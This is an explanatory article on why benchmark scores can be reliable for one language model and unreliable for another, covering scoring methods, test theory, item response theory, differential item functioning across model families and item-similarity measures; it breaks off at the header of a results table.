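# Why the same benchmark can be reliable for one language model and unreliable for another

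## What a benchmark score assumes about the model being tested

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers. Researchers give the same collection to many models and publish one number for each, usually the percentage of correct answers. An item is a single question or task together with its scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, a model's score on a benchmark of N items is the sum of its item scores divided by N.

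People read a difference between two benchmark scores as a difference between the models because both models answered the same items. This reading also assumes that every item deserves equal weight and that a miss by one model is the same kind of event as a miss by another, since an average treats them that way. Whether those assumptions are fair depends on how the tester obtains the answers and on what each model learned before the test.

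### Two ways of getting an answer

Take a made-up multiple-choice item, with B as the right answer:

Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium

Under likelihood scoring the model writes nothing at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The testing program therefore feeds in the question and the options, adds the word "Answer:", and reads off the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose they are 0.31 for A, 0.42 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.02 for D, with the remaining 0.17 spread over everything else the model might have produced. B has the highest figure, so the program records B and the item earns 1. A model with 0.99 on B would earn the same 1. (Some programs compare the probabilities of the options' full wording instead of their letters, and the two methods can pick different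 answers.)

With written answers, the program supplies the same question and the model writes a reply, which may include several lines of reasoning before it settles on B. A marking program, or sometimes a person or another model, then finds the answer in the reply and checks it against the key. A model that gives B a probability of only 0.42 when it has to answer immediately may arrive at carbon dioxide nearly every time if it can work through the question first. But it may also write "CO2" without a letter and lose the point because the marking program was looking for a B. Testers also often let the model choose each piece of text partly at random, so the reply can differ from one run to the next.

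Likelihood scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which is the main reason so much of the detailed evidence on this subject comes from small and mid-sized models with downloadable weights. The strongest models of late 2026 mostly write out their answers, and results from likelihood scoring may not hold when written answers are scored instead.

### What a model brings to an item

A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes as one unit, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. A tokeniser is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Model families use different tokenisers, so "carbon dioxide" might be two tokens for one model and four for another.

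A model's prior is the probability it gives an answer before considering the question. Suppose we delete the question about plants and leave only the lettered options and the word "Answer:". If the model still gives A a probability of 0.30, then nearly all of the 0.31 in the example came from its prior.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. In the example, B's share among the four letters is 0.42 divided by 0.83, or about 0.51. A well-calibrated model is right on about half of the items where its top-scoring letter has a share near 0.51, so a model that is right on only a third of them is overconfident.

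Exposure means anything in a model's training data that is relevant to the benchmark. The clearest case is a test item copied from a web page along with its answer. Exposure also includes near copies of items, extensive text on the same subject, and examples of the lettered answer format.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi argued in September 2025 that a benchmark is an instrument "relative to a model", because a model's priors, tokenisation, calibration and pre-training exposure all change which items are similar for that model. The argument appears in an appendix (B.8) to their paper on HARMONY, a score from 0 to 1 meant to show how evenly a model's accuracy is spread over the groups of items in a benchmark. They form those groups with predictive similarity, a measure computed from one model's own output probabilities, so every model gets its own grouping. They defend this choice in the appendix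 on the grounds that a single grouping for all models could give two of them the same HARMONY even though they handle the items quite differently. On their view, one model can perform evenly across a benchmark while another does well only in certain parts of it.

This is a short argument for a design decision, and Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi do not test the four factors separately. For example, they do not change a model's tokeniser while holding its training data fixed to see whether the groups change. Their sentence is also about similarity between items. Extending it to difficulty would need separate evidence, although the extension is natural, since an item will surely be easier for a model that has memorised it. They use only open models, from five families and with at most 70 billion parameters.

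### Reliability belongs to scores

The general idea is much older than language models. In *Statistical Methods in Psychology Journals*, the 1999 guidelines he wrote for a task force of the American Psychological Association, Wilkinson reminds researchers that "a test is not reliable or unreliable". The guidelines treat reliability as a property of the scores that a particular population of examinees gets on the test. They therefore advise researchers to calculate it for their own data, even when their study is not about testing.

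Kline's *Psychometrics* (2020) gives an example that applies well to language models. A reaction-time test that collects responses through video game controllers may yield precise scores for teenagers but imprecise ones for elderly people who have never used a controller. The task is the same for both groups, and the imprecision comes from the elderly people's unfamiliarity with the equipment. Kline also cites Bruce Thompson and Tammi Vacha-Haase (2000), who suspected that the false belief that tests themselves can be reliable encourages a "black box" mentality. Researchers assume that someone else, usually the test's author, has already established the reliability and that it will hold in any new sample. Benchmark users could make the same assumption by trusting checks that the benchmark's makers ran on an earlier year's models.

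Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) revive the objection for language models in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They point out that psychologists fit a test's items and scoring to a defined population, and that the scores may lose their meaning outside it. For example, nobody would use the SAT, which was built for older adolescents, to assess young children. They mainly criticize using human exams and personality inventories on models, but they also apply the point to comparisons among models.

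Classical test theory turns "reliability" into a number. It treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E. The reliability coefficient, as *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* defines it, is the ratio of true-score variance to total observed variance. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the observed variance is the sum of the other two:

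reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. Suppose two groups take the same test, and its random error has an SD of 2 points in both. In a mixed group whose true scores have an SD of 10, the coefficient is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. In a group of near-equals whose true scores have an SD of only 2, it is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.50. By Kline's rules of thumb, 0.96 is excellent, good enough for decisions about scholarships, while 0.50 is the point below which researchers should probably not analyse the scores at all.

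The systematic review *Measurement properties, interpretability and feasibility of instruments measuring oral health* suggests that some instruments may have shown poor reliability because the dependent adults in the studies were too much alike. Similarly, a benchmark's reliability coefficient will be high on a leaderboard that mixes tiny and very large models, but it may fall sharply if only the half-dozen leaders are kept, a point or two apart, even though the benchmark is unchanged.

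The coefficient compares differences between test-takers with noise, so it has no useful meaning for a single model. Setting the true-score variance to zero would give 0 / (0 + 4) = 0, and the result would still be zero on a far less noisy test. A claim that a benchmark is reliable for one model and unreliable for another therefore can't be about this coefficient.

For a single model, only the error remains, meaning the spread of its scores over repeated testing. Psychologists usually have to estimate that spread from a whole group, because a person who takes the same test fifty times gets tired and remembers the questions. A model can start afresh every time, so testers can measure its spread directly if they can pay for the extra runs.

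The coefficient has another limitation, even when there are plenty of models. Many versions of it are correlations between two sets of scores, so they depend on whether test-takers keep their relative positions. Kline gives the example of five people who score 10, 15, 25, 32 and 36 on one occasion and 15, 20, 30, 37 and 41 on the next. Everyone has gained five points, and the correlation is 1.0. If a new prompt raised every model's score by five points, the coefficient would also be 1.0, but anyone who had quoted an old score as a measure of what the model can do would be off by five points.

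### Four senses of reliability

A tester has to decide what counts as repeating the measurement. *Educational Measurement* (2026) offers no universally correct answer, because the conditions an investigator allows to vary depend mainly on how the scores will be used. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) names three familiar choices, which are different occasions, different editions of a test and different raters. Benchmark scores need a slightly different set, and four senses of "reliable" are enough for the discussion below.

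Repeatability means that rerunning the test with the same model, items and settings gives the same score. Psychologists call the corresponding property test–retest reliability. Under likelihood scoring it is nearly automatic, because the same input should give almost the same probabilities. With written answers it has to be checked by running the test several times. Repeatability is the weakest of the four senses. Sühr and colleagues imagine strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may return a value even though the robot has no pulse. The monitor could return the same value every time and still not be measuring a heart rate.

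Format stability means that the score survives changes that should not matter, such as a new order of the options or a different phrase before the answer. The closest method in psychology is alternate forms, in which the same people take two versions of a test, although those versions contain different items rather than the same items in a new format. In the plant question, moving carbon dioxide from B to A would help a model with a strong prior for A, which previously had to overcome that prior to answer correctly. Sühr and colleagues list sensitivity to answer order among the known faults of benchmarks. A perfectly repeatable score can still lack format stability, because a rerun keeps the options in the same order.

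An average score is representative if it gives a fair picture of the model's scores on the parts of the benchmark. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects. On these questions, a model that gets 80% of the chemistry and 60% of the law right would score 62.9% overall, while a model that gets 60% and 65% would score 64.3%. The second model would rank higher despite being twenty points worse at chemistry, because most of the questions are about law. If the two subjects counted equally, the first model would win by 70% to 62.5%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi use "robust" in this sense when they write that a benchmark can be robust for one model but not for another.

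A high reliability coefficient does not guarantee that a test's items are representative. The usual measure of how consistent the items are with one another is Cronbach's alpha. Kline warns that alpha rises with the length of the test as well as with the agreement between items, and benchmarks often have thousands of items. For standardised items, alpha equals Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two items. A test with 200 items and an average correlation of only 0.02 still has an alpha of 0.80.

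Comparability means that equal scores from two models stand for equal ability, and it is the most demanding of the four. Psychologists have a formal condition for it, measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 definition by Meredith. Write X for the answers to the items, ξ for the underlying ability and g for the group a test-taker belongs to. The condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every level of ability y and every group g,

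where F is the distribution of the answers. In words: once we know how able a test-taker is, knowing the group as well should tell us nothing more about the answers. Two models that know equally much chemistry break the condition if one of them saw a tenth of the questions in training. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together, gives researchers a way to look for such breaks one item at a time; when an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability, they speak of differential item functioning.

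This condition is hard to check for language models. Psychologists comparing native and non-native speakers of English, for example, can test many people in each group and estimate how strongly each item reflects the underlying ability in that group. A language model is a single test-taker, so a researcher must first decide which models to group together, whether by family, size or training data. Sühr and colleagues count more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of them are closely related, and a few hundred variants of one model may not amount to a population.

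## Whether item difficulty carries over from one model to another

Researchers usually estimate how hard a benchmark's items are from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The share of models that miss an item is a simple measure of its difficulty, but it also depends on the models' abilities, so an item looks easier when only strong models attempt it. Researchers use item response theory (IRT) to separate an item's difficulty from the models' abilities by estimating the difficulties and abilities that together best reproduce the table.

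### One difficulty for every model

The simplest version has one parameter per item:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Take a weaker model with θ = 0 and a stronger one with θ = 2:

| | Easy item (b = −1) | Hard item (b = 1) |
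|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Stronger model (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% |

On the easy item, the weaker model's odds of success are 2.7 to 1 and the stronger model's are 20 to 1, or 7.4 times as high. On the hard item, the odds are 0.37 to 1 and 2.7 to 1, again a factor of 7.4. The factor must be the same on every item because the item's difficulty, b, cancels out, leaving only the gap between the two models' abilities.

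This is a strong assumption. If two models have the same θ, the formula gives them the same chance of answering each item correctly, even if one was trained on far more chemistry and the other on far more law. Richer versions of IRT also give models of equal ability identical chances, because the parameters they add all belong to the item. The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by a number for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, the three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses, and the four-parameter version adds a ceiling.

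The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so a difficulty of 1 is meaningful only relative to the other items and models in the same table.

### How well a single scale predicts

The assumption works better in practice than it sounds. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a neural network around the four-parameter formula and trained it on the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It correctly predicted about 80% of the answers they had held back, compared with 72% for the best conventional way of fitting the formula. They write that the usual assumptions of IRT, including a single ability, "generally hold" for language models. However, they held back individual answers rather than whole models, so the network was trained on many other answers from every model it was predicting.

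Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, took the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU test items, split the models at random into two groups of 500, and estimated the item difficulties separately in each group. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992.

That number mostly shows that 500 models are enough to estimate an item's average difficulty accurately. Paquin and Jain count only 50 combinations of base family and size among the 1,000 models. A random split puts closely related models in both groups, so the two groups would agree even if quite different items were hard for Llama models and Qwen models.

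A stricter check is to estimate item difficulties on some models and use them on others. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters. They fitted the one-parameter formula to 80% of the models, used it to pick the most informative half of the items, and ranked the remaining models on that half and on the full set. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.972 on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, and 1.000 on a multilingual version of MMLU. With a random half of the items, it was about 0.96 on MGSM and about 0.7 on MMLU, so the estimated difficulties helped a lot on MMLU but hardly at all on MGSM.

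### When an item is harder for one family

In IRT, Meredith's condition of measurement invariance requires an item's difficulty b to be the same for every group of models. When it isn't, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). For example, if an item has b = 0 for family A and b = 1.1 for family B, a model from family A with ability θ = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, while an equally able model from family B has a 25% chance.

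Comparing the families' overall pass rates will not reveal this, because one family may simply be stronger. The standard remedy is the Mantel–Haenszel method, in which the researcher compares only models of similar ability. Here are two invented items and 100 models from each family, sorted into two bands by their total scores:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, strong band | 60 of 80 pass (75%) | 15 of 20 pass (75%) |
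| Item 1, weak band | 5 of 20 pass (25%) | 20 of 80 pass (25%) |
| Item 1, all models | 65% | 35% |
| Item 2, strong band | 60 of 80 pass (75%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
| Item 2, weak band | 10 of 20 pass (50%) | 20 of 80 pass (25%) |
| Item 2, all models | 70% | 30% |

Item 1 has a 30-point gap between the families but no DIF, because the gap arises only from family A having more strong models. On item 2, family A's odds are three times family B's in both bands (3 to 1 against 1 to 1, and 1 to 1 against 1 to 3). The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.1, which is the same shift in difficulty as in the example above.

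With hundreds of items, some will show a large odds ratio by luck. To guard against this, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, sorts models into three ability bands and simulates 5,000 tables of answers in which no item has any DIF. Its strictest cutoff is the value that the most extreme item exceeds in only 5% of the simulated tables.

Invariance can fail much more severely than in these examples when a test designed for people is given to language models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The five personality factors found in people's answers to the questionnaire did not appear cleanly in the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Two families of language models presumably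 differ less from each other than a language model differs from a person.

People disagree about what differential item functioning (DIF) implies about an item. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the traditional view, that an item flagged for DIF probably measures something besides the intended ability. It adds that models with different architectures and training data may have such different "world models" that the same question means different things to them.

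Maeda and Lu (2025) give a reason to be less suspicious of items flagged for differential item functioning (DIF). In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, they trained language models to predict DIF between groups of school pupils from the wording of 42,180 test items. Many of the words they linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

The same thing could easily happen with MMLU. If two families have equal overall scores but one knows more chemistry, the chemistry items will show DIF. They would still be good chemistry items, and deleting them would hide a real difference between the families. DIF breaks the assumption of a single difficulty scale even when the item is sound.

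### Direct tests between families of models

Few researchers have directly tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families, and the main attempts date from the autumn of 2026. The most thorough is Zheng and Yang's (2026) *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*. The closest earlier work they cite is a course report on Llama and Qwen models.

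They took the answers of between 1,823 and 5,000 open models to each of five benchmarks and assigned models to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Then they modelled the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = (this model's abilities, as they bear on this item) + (how easy the item is) + δ(item, family)

The first term can cover many abilities at once, and Zheng and Yang estimated it without using the family labels. It should therefore capture a family's general strength in chemistry without affecting δ, which solves much of the chemistry problem. An item's DIF is the difference between its largest and smallest δ.

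Next they ranked models again using only the half of the items with the least DIF, weighted to keep the same mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they split the accounts that had published the models into two halves, chose the items using models from one half, and ranked models from the other.

The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models of different families reversing. But on four of the benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of the pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Some swapping is inevitable with half the items gone, so Zheng and Yang compared these figures with those from random halves of the same make-up. On MMLU, for example, 40.7% of the close pairs swapped, against 16.3% for a typical random half. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, was the exception, with 33.8% against 34.7%.

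Close pairs from the same family also swapped about 10 points more often than under random halves, so some of the extra swapping has nothing to do with families. For pairs from different families, the increase was 6.7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently from the change of items, so these results don't support a complaint that benchmarks favour a particular family, such as Qwen or Llama.

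Zheng and Yang chose how many abilities to include based on how well they could predict held-out answers. The number ranged from 8 to 128, depending on the benchmark. Part of this may reflect groups of closely related fine-tuned models that share unusual response patterns, but even 8 is far more than the one ability that a single scale assumes.

Paquin and Jain also ran Mantel–Haenszel tests between architecture families on MMLU and found differential item functioning, though they treat this as a supplementary result. Their main analysis gives more support to a single ability scale. When they estimated two abilities for each model, one for science and mathematics subjects and one for everything else, the two correlated at 0.965. For 83.5% of the models, they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions were mostly models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose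 ability in science and mathematics was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability elsewhere.

These findings are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose 100 items are unusually easy for family A, and another 100 are unusually easy for family B by the same amount. The differences cancel in the total score, so both families appear to fit one scale. A benchmark can therefore have a lot of DIF and still rank models sensibly, as long as readers don't give much weight to one-point gaps.

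### Items that stronger models get wrong

Another way to test the single scale is to line up models from weakest to strongest and look for items on which the stronger ones do worse. Under the one-parameter formula, this should happen only by chance. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran their version of this test, BSDProbe, on three line-ups ("axes") of six models each. One contains Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and another Qwen2.5 models over nearly the same range. The third, the mixed axis, contains three Llama models, two GLM models and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

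Each model wrote 20 answers to every item, so these results don't depend on likelihood scoring. Hu and colleagues ordered the models by their accuracy on the benchmark. For each item they found the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never falls along the order, and measured how much worse it fitted than the actual rates. They flagged an item if sampling luck would produce so bad a fit no more than about 5% of the time. These are the percentages of items they flagged:

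| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 8.87 | 3.79 | 28.13 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 8.18 | 4.25 | 7.27 |
| MMLU | 31.80 | 26.78 | 31.04 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.25 | 48.21 | 57.59 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 20.04 | 20.34 | 27.48 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 25.28 | 25.82 | 36.96 |

GSM8K appears to be a clear case of item difficulty depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, items are flagged for breaking the expected order no more often than chance would predict, but in a mix of model families, more than a quarter of the items break it.

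The most obvious other possible explanation is flawed items. One GSM8K problem asks how many reports Vince staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM at 30 reports every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the answer key has 360 because whoever wrote it counted only three hours. The three largest Qwen3 models answered 1,800 every time and got no credit, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 360 in 19 of its 20 answers, so the item appears to be harder for better models.

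Hu and colleagues show one such item from each benchmark and do not estimate how many of the flags come from flaws, but we can set rough limits. A wrong answer key is wrong on all three axes, so it can hardly explain a jump from 3.79% to 28.13% on the same problems. For MMLU, Paquin and Jain use an earlier audit's figure of 6.49% for mislabelled items. At that rate, mislabelled items could account for at most about a quarter of the flags, although ambiguous questions would add to that.

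Near-ties are a more serious worry. Four of the six models on the mixed axis score between 92.0% and 94.5% on GSM8K, so their order is close to arbitrary, and an item that separates them is about as likely to go against the order as with it. But the largest Qwen models score just as close together, and their axes have few flags. The most likely reason is that models tend to fail on the same problems within a family but on different ones across families. Difficulty would then depend at least partly on the model. Marking may have contributed too. The larger GLM model leads the mixed group on all five other benchmarks but comes third on GSM8K, possibly because of how it writes its answers.

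On about half of GPQA's items, however, a weaker model outscores a stronger one even within a single family. The smallest models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always picks B on items it can't solve will get such an item right 20 times out of 20 if the correct answer is B, while a better model that misunderstands the chemistry may get it wrong every time.

The GPQA flags are also less stable. When Hu and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 analysis with 15 answers per model instead of 20, about 10% of their decisions about GPQA items changed, compared with under 2% for GSM8K. This instability is too small to explain a rate near 50% by itself, but the high rate is still poor evidence of differences between families.

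### Letting a few items stand for the rest

Running a model on a full benchmark can be expensive, so several groups have tried to estimate its score from a few dozen items, which tests in practice whether difficulty carries over between models. The anchor points method, which Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, clusters items on which a set of "source" models got similar results. A new model then answers only the item at the centre of each cluster, and each answer counts in proportion to the cluster's size. This works only if items that were interchangeable for the source models are also interchangeable for the new one.

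Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, found that items with similar results across the source models often have less similar results across other models. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the average distance between an item and its cluster's centre was 10.09 when they described the items by the source models' results, and 12.48 when they kept the same centres but used other models' results.

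The 24% rise probably overstates the problem. Any method that picks centres to fit one set of data will fit new data somewhat worse, even if the two sets of models are alike, and Yuan and colleagues split the models at random.

Their better evidence comes from choosing items separately for each model. In their method, TailoredBench, a new model first answers 10 fixed items. The program finds the source models with the most similar results on those items, forms new clusters using only these models, and picks another 10 to 30 items for the new model to answer. Across five benchmarks and more than 300 models, the average error of the estimates was 31.4% lower than that of the best rival method.

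The gain varied a lot between benchmarks. With 20 items on HellaSwag, the average error fell from 6 percentage points to 2. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture, the gain was almost zero, and with 40 items TailoredBench did very slightly worse. TailoredBench also adjusts each estimate using the similar models' results on the unseen items, so not all of the improvement comes from choosing items for each model.

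A random split still leaves relatives of the new model among the source models. To remove them, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, held out one whole family at a time, such as all the Qwen models or all of Meta's Llama models, and chose items using 30 models from other families. Their method picks items that are informative about the total score but not redundant with one another, then uses the source models' results to weight them. Its typical error rose by 1% when the family was new. The error rose by about 20% for the anchor points method and by about 12% for gp-IRT, a method based on item response theory. Both of these increases are within the study's margins of uncertainty.

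An unfamiliar model family is therefore a fairly small obstacle to estimating a total score. The estimate can be accurate even if some items are harder or easier for the new family than for others, because errors on individual items can cancel, just as they do in a ranking.

The method did much worse on models stronger than those used to choose the items. When Bowyer and colleagues chose items using the weaker half of the models and tested the method on the top 30%, its error grew to nearly six times its usual size, and it did far worse than averaging a random sample of items. A likely reason is that very strong models pass nearly all of the chosen items, so their results on those items barely differ.

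The IRT method's error less than doubled in the same test, which is some evidence for a shared difficulty scale, although the random sample still did better. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than the models in most of these data sets, so for them a random sample looks safer than a selection based on older and weaker models.

### The same questions in another language

Dhar and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the language of the items, estimating difficulties separately for each language. If difficulty depended only on the underlying problem, an arithmetic question would be about as hard, relative to the other questions, in Telugu as in English.

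The difficulties agreed to some extent. On the maths problems, their rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. The sharpness parameter of the richer IRT formulas, which is meant to show how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10.

They then tested each item for DIF. Each language's difficulty scale has its own arbitrary zero, so they first aligned the scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. Of the remaining items, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language being harder overall. The average shift on the maths problems was 1.14 units, enough to lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to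 24%. Counting the stable quarter as unshifted would still leave shares of about 36% and 24%.

Some of these shifts must come from poor translation, which would be a fault in the items. Even so, the study shows how much an item's difficulty can depend on the exact text a model receives. Rankings again changed less than item difficulty did. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items using answers in one language and ranked held-out models in another, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.949 for the maths problems and 0.877 for MMLU.

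### Difficulty defined for one model

These tests all measure departures from a common difficulty scale. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) instead define difficulty relative to a chosen class of models, V. An item is easy for V if models in that class can get a lot of information about the answer from the question.

To measure this they use two versions of a model. One sees the question x, and the other has learned to predict answers with the question left blank (∅). If y is the correct answer, the pointwise V-information, or PVI, of the item is

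PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g[∅](y) is the probability of the correct answer without the question and g′[x](y) is its probability with the question. The result is in bits. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.21 when the question is blank and 0.42 when it can read it. The probability has doubled, so the PVI is 1 bit. If another model starts at 0.60 and drops to 0.42, the PVI is −0.5 bits, and the question has actually misled it. Both models end up at 0.42, but the item is much harder for the second one in this sense. The average PVI over a data set is its usable information, which measures how easy the whole set is for that kind of model. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) extends the measure to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

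PVI avoids the assumption that difficulty carries over, since it needs no answers from other models. But a low PVI doesn't always mean that the model is likely to fail. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 with the question blank and 0.97 after reading it, the PVI is only 0.03 bits, which would make the item look hard even though the model almost always gets it right. Testers also can't compute PVI directly for a model that returns only written answers, without their probabilities.

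## Measuring which items a model treats as alike

PVI describes one item at a time, so to tell whether a model treats two items as alike, we have to compare its behaviour on both. Knowing that it got both right isn't enough, since a strong model gets most items right. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) compares the model's full predictions, using a measure called predictive similarity. Two items are alike on this measure if the model predicts similar text as it processes each question followed by the correct answer.

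The idea has precedents. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents a sentence by the distribution a model assigns to its possible continuations, so two sentences with similar distributions are treated as close in meaning. *kNN Prompting* (2023) stores the whole next-token distribution for each labelled example, then classifies a new example by finding the stored distributions nearest to its own. That method uses the distribution before the answer begins, while predictive similarity also uses the distributions inside the answer, which makes its results harder to interpret.

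### From two items to one number

The correct answer to the plant question is "carbon dioxide", which a tokeniser might cut into two tokens, "carbon" and "dioxide". The program gives the model the question and records the probability the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary of coming next. It then adds "carbon", even if the model would have written something else, and records the probabilities again. Most of the probability will then probably go to "dioxide". Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi feed in the correct answer so that an early mistake by the model can't distort all its later predictions.

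The program averages the distributions over the answer's T tokens:

p̄(x) = (1/T) × [p(next token | question) + p(next token | question, first answer token) + …]

If the scored answer is a single letter, T is 1 and there is nothing to average.

Next comes the comparison of two items, i and j. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution p to another distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v.

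To see what it means, imagine drawing tokens at random from p, and dividing each token's probability under p by its probability under q. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as it becomes easier to tell from the drawn tokens which distribution they came from. It also depends on the direction of the comparison, so the program takes half the sum of the two directions:

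D(i, j) = ½ × [KL(p̄ᵢ‖p̄ⱼ) + KL(p̄ⱼ‖p̄ᵢ)]

Finally, it divides D by the median M of all the pairs in the benchmark and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

S(i, j) = exp(−D(i, j) / M)

Here is an example with a vocabulary of only three tokens. Suppose the averaged distributions for three items are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The divergence from the first to the second is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027. The other values follow in the same way:

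| Pair | KL, one way | KL, other way | D | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.97 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 1.168 | 1.168 | 1.168 | 0.33 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 1.002 | 1.102 | 1.052 | 0.37 |

A divergence of 1.168 means that a token drawn from the first item's distribution is typically about 3.2 times as likely under that distribution as under the third item's. For the first and second items, the factor is only 1.03.

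The median here is 1.052, so the pair at the median has a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't say whether they take the median of the half-sums, as in this example, or of the full sums. With the full sums, the similarities would be 0.99, 0.57 and 0.61, with the pairs in the same order.

Dividing by the median makes the measure relative to the benchmark. If another model's divergences were all a hundred times smaller, its three similarities would be the same as these, even though it hardly distinguished between the items. Removing some items from a benchmark can also change the median, and therefore the similarity of two items that remain. A similarity of 0.9 therefore means that two items are close compared with other pairs in the same benchmark for the same model.

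### Other ways to compare items

The simplest alternative measures the proportion of adjacent word pairs that two texts share. It can rate questions with different answers as more similar than questions with the same answer. "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?" and "What process stores glucose in cells?" share two of their ten distinct word pairs, so their similarity is 0.2. "Which process produces ATP from sugar molecules?" has the same answer as the first question but shares no word pairs with it, so their similarity is 0.

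A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text. Two texts count as similar if their embeddings, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. The embeddings usually come from a separate network built for this purpose, such as MiniLM, so the similarities are the same whichever model is being tested. A researcher can also take the embeddings from inside the tested model, which makes the similarities depend on that model.

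Items can also be compared by their gradients. An item's gradient shows how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make the correct answer more probable, and two items are similar if those changes are similar. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) uses this similarity to make training data more diverse. It computes the gradients with a ready-made proxy model and reports that its diversity measure stays informative when a different model is trained on the data. That is convenient for building training sets, but a fixed proxy can't show anything specific to the model under test.

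The last group of measures needs a pool of models. *Anchor Points* (2023) defines two items as similar if the same models tend to be confident in the correct answers to both. Another measure fits an IRT formula with many abilities to the pool's right and wrong answers, then compares the items' fitted parameters. Both measures give one set of similarities for the whole pool rather than a separate set for each model.

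### A test with paraphrases and lookalikes

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a small benchmark called RedundantQA to find out which measures respond to meaning and which to wording. Each set has a reference question, two paraphrases that test the same knowledge, and two lookalikes that reuse the wording but test different knowledge. For example, the reference question "Who was the first president of the United States?" has a lookalike about the first vice president.

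The dataset began with three handwritten sets for each of four domains (biology, economics, history and popular culture). Gemini 2.0 Flash used these as examples to generate 100 more per domain, then checked whether the paraphrases had the same answer as the reference question and the lookalikes had different ones. After human experts reviewed the results, 255 sets remained, only 39 of them in economics.

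The table gives the shares of paraphrases and of lookalikes that each measure classified as similar to the reference question. A good measure should classify many paraphrases and few lookalikes as similar.

| Measure | Where the similarity comes from | Paraphrases found | Lookalikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
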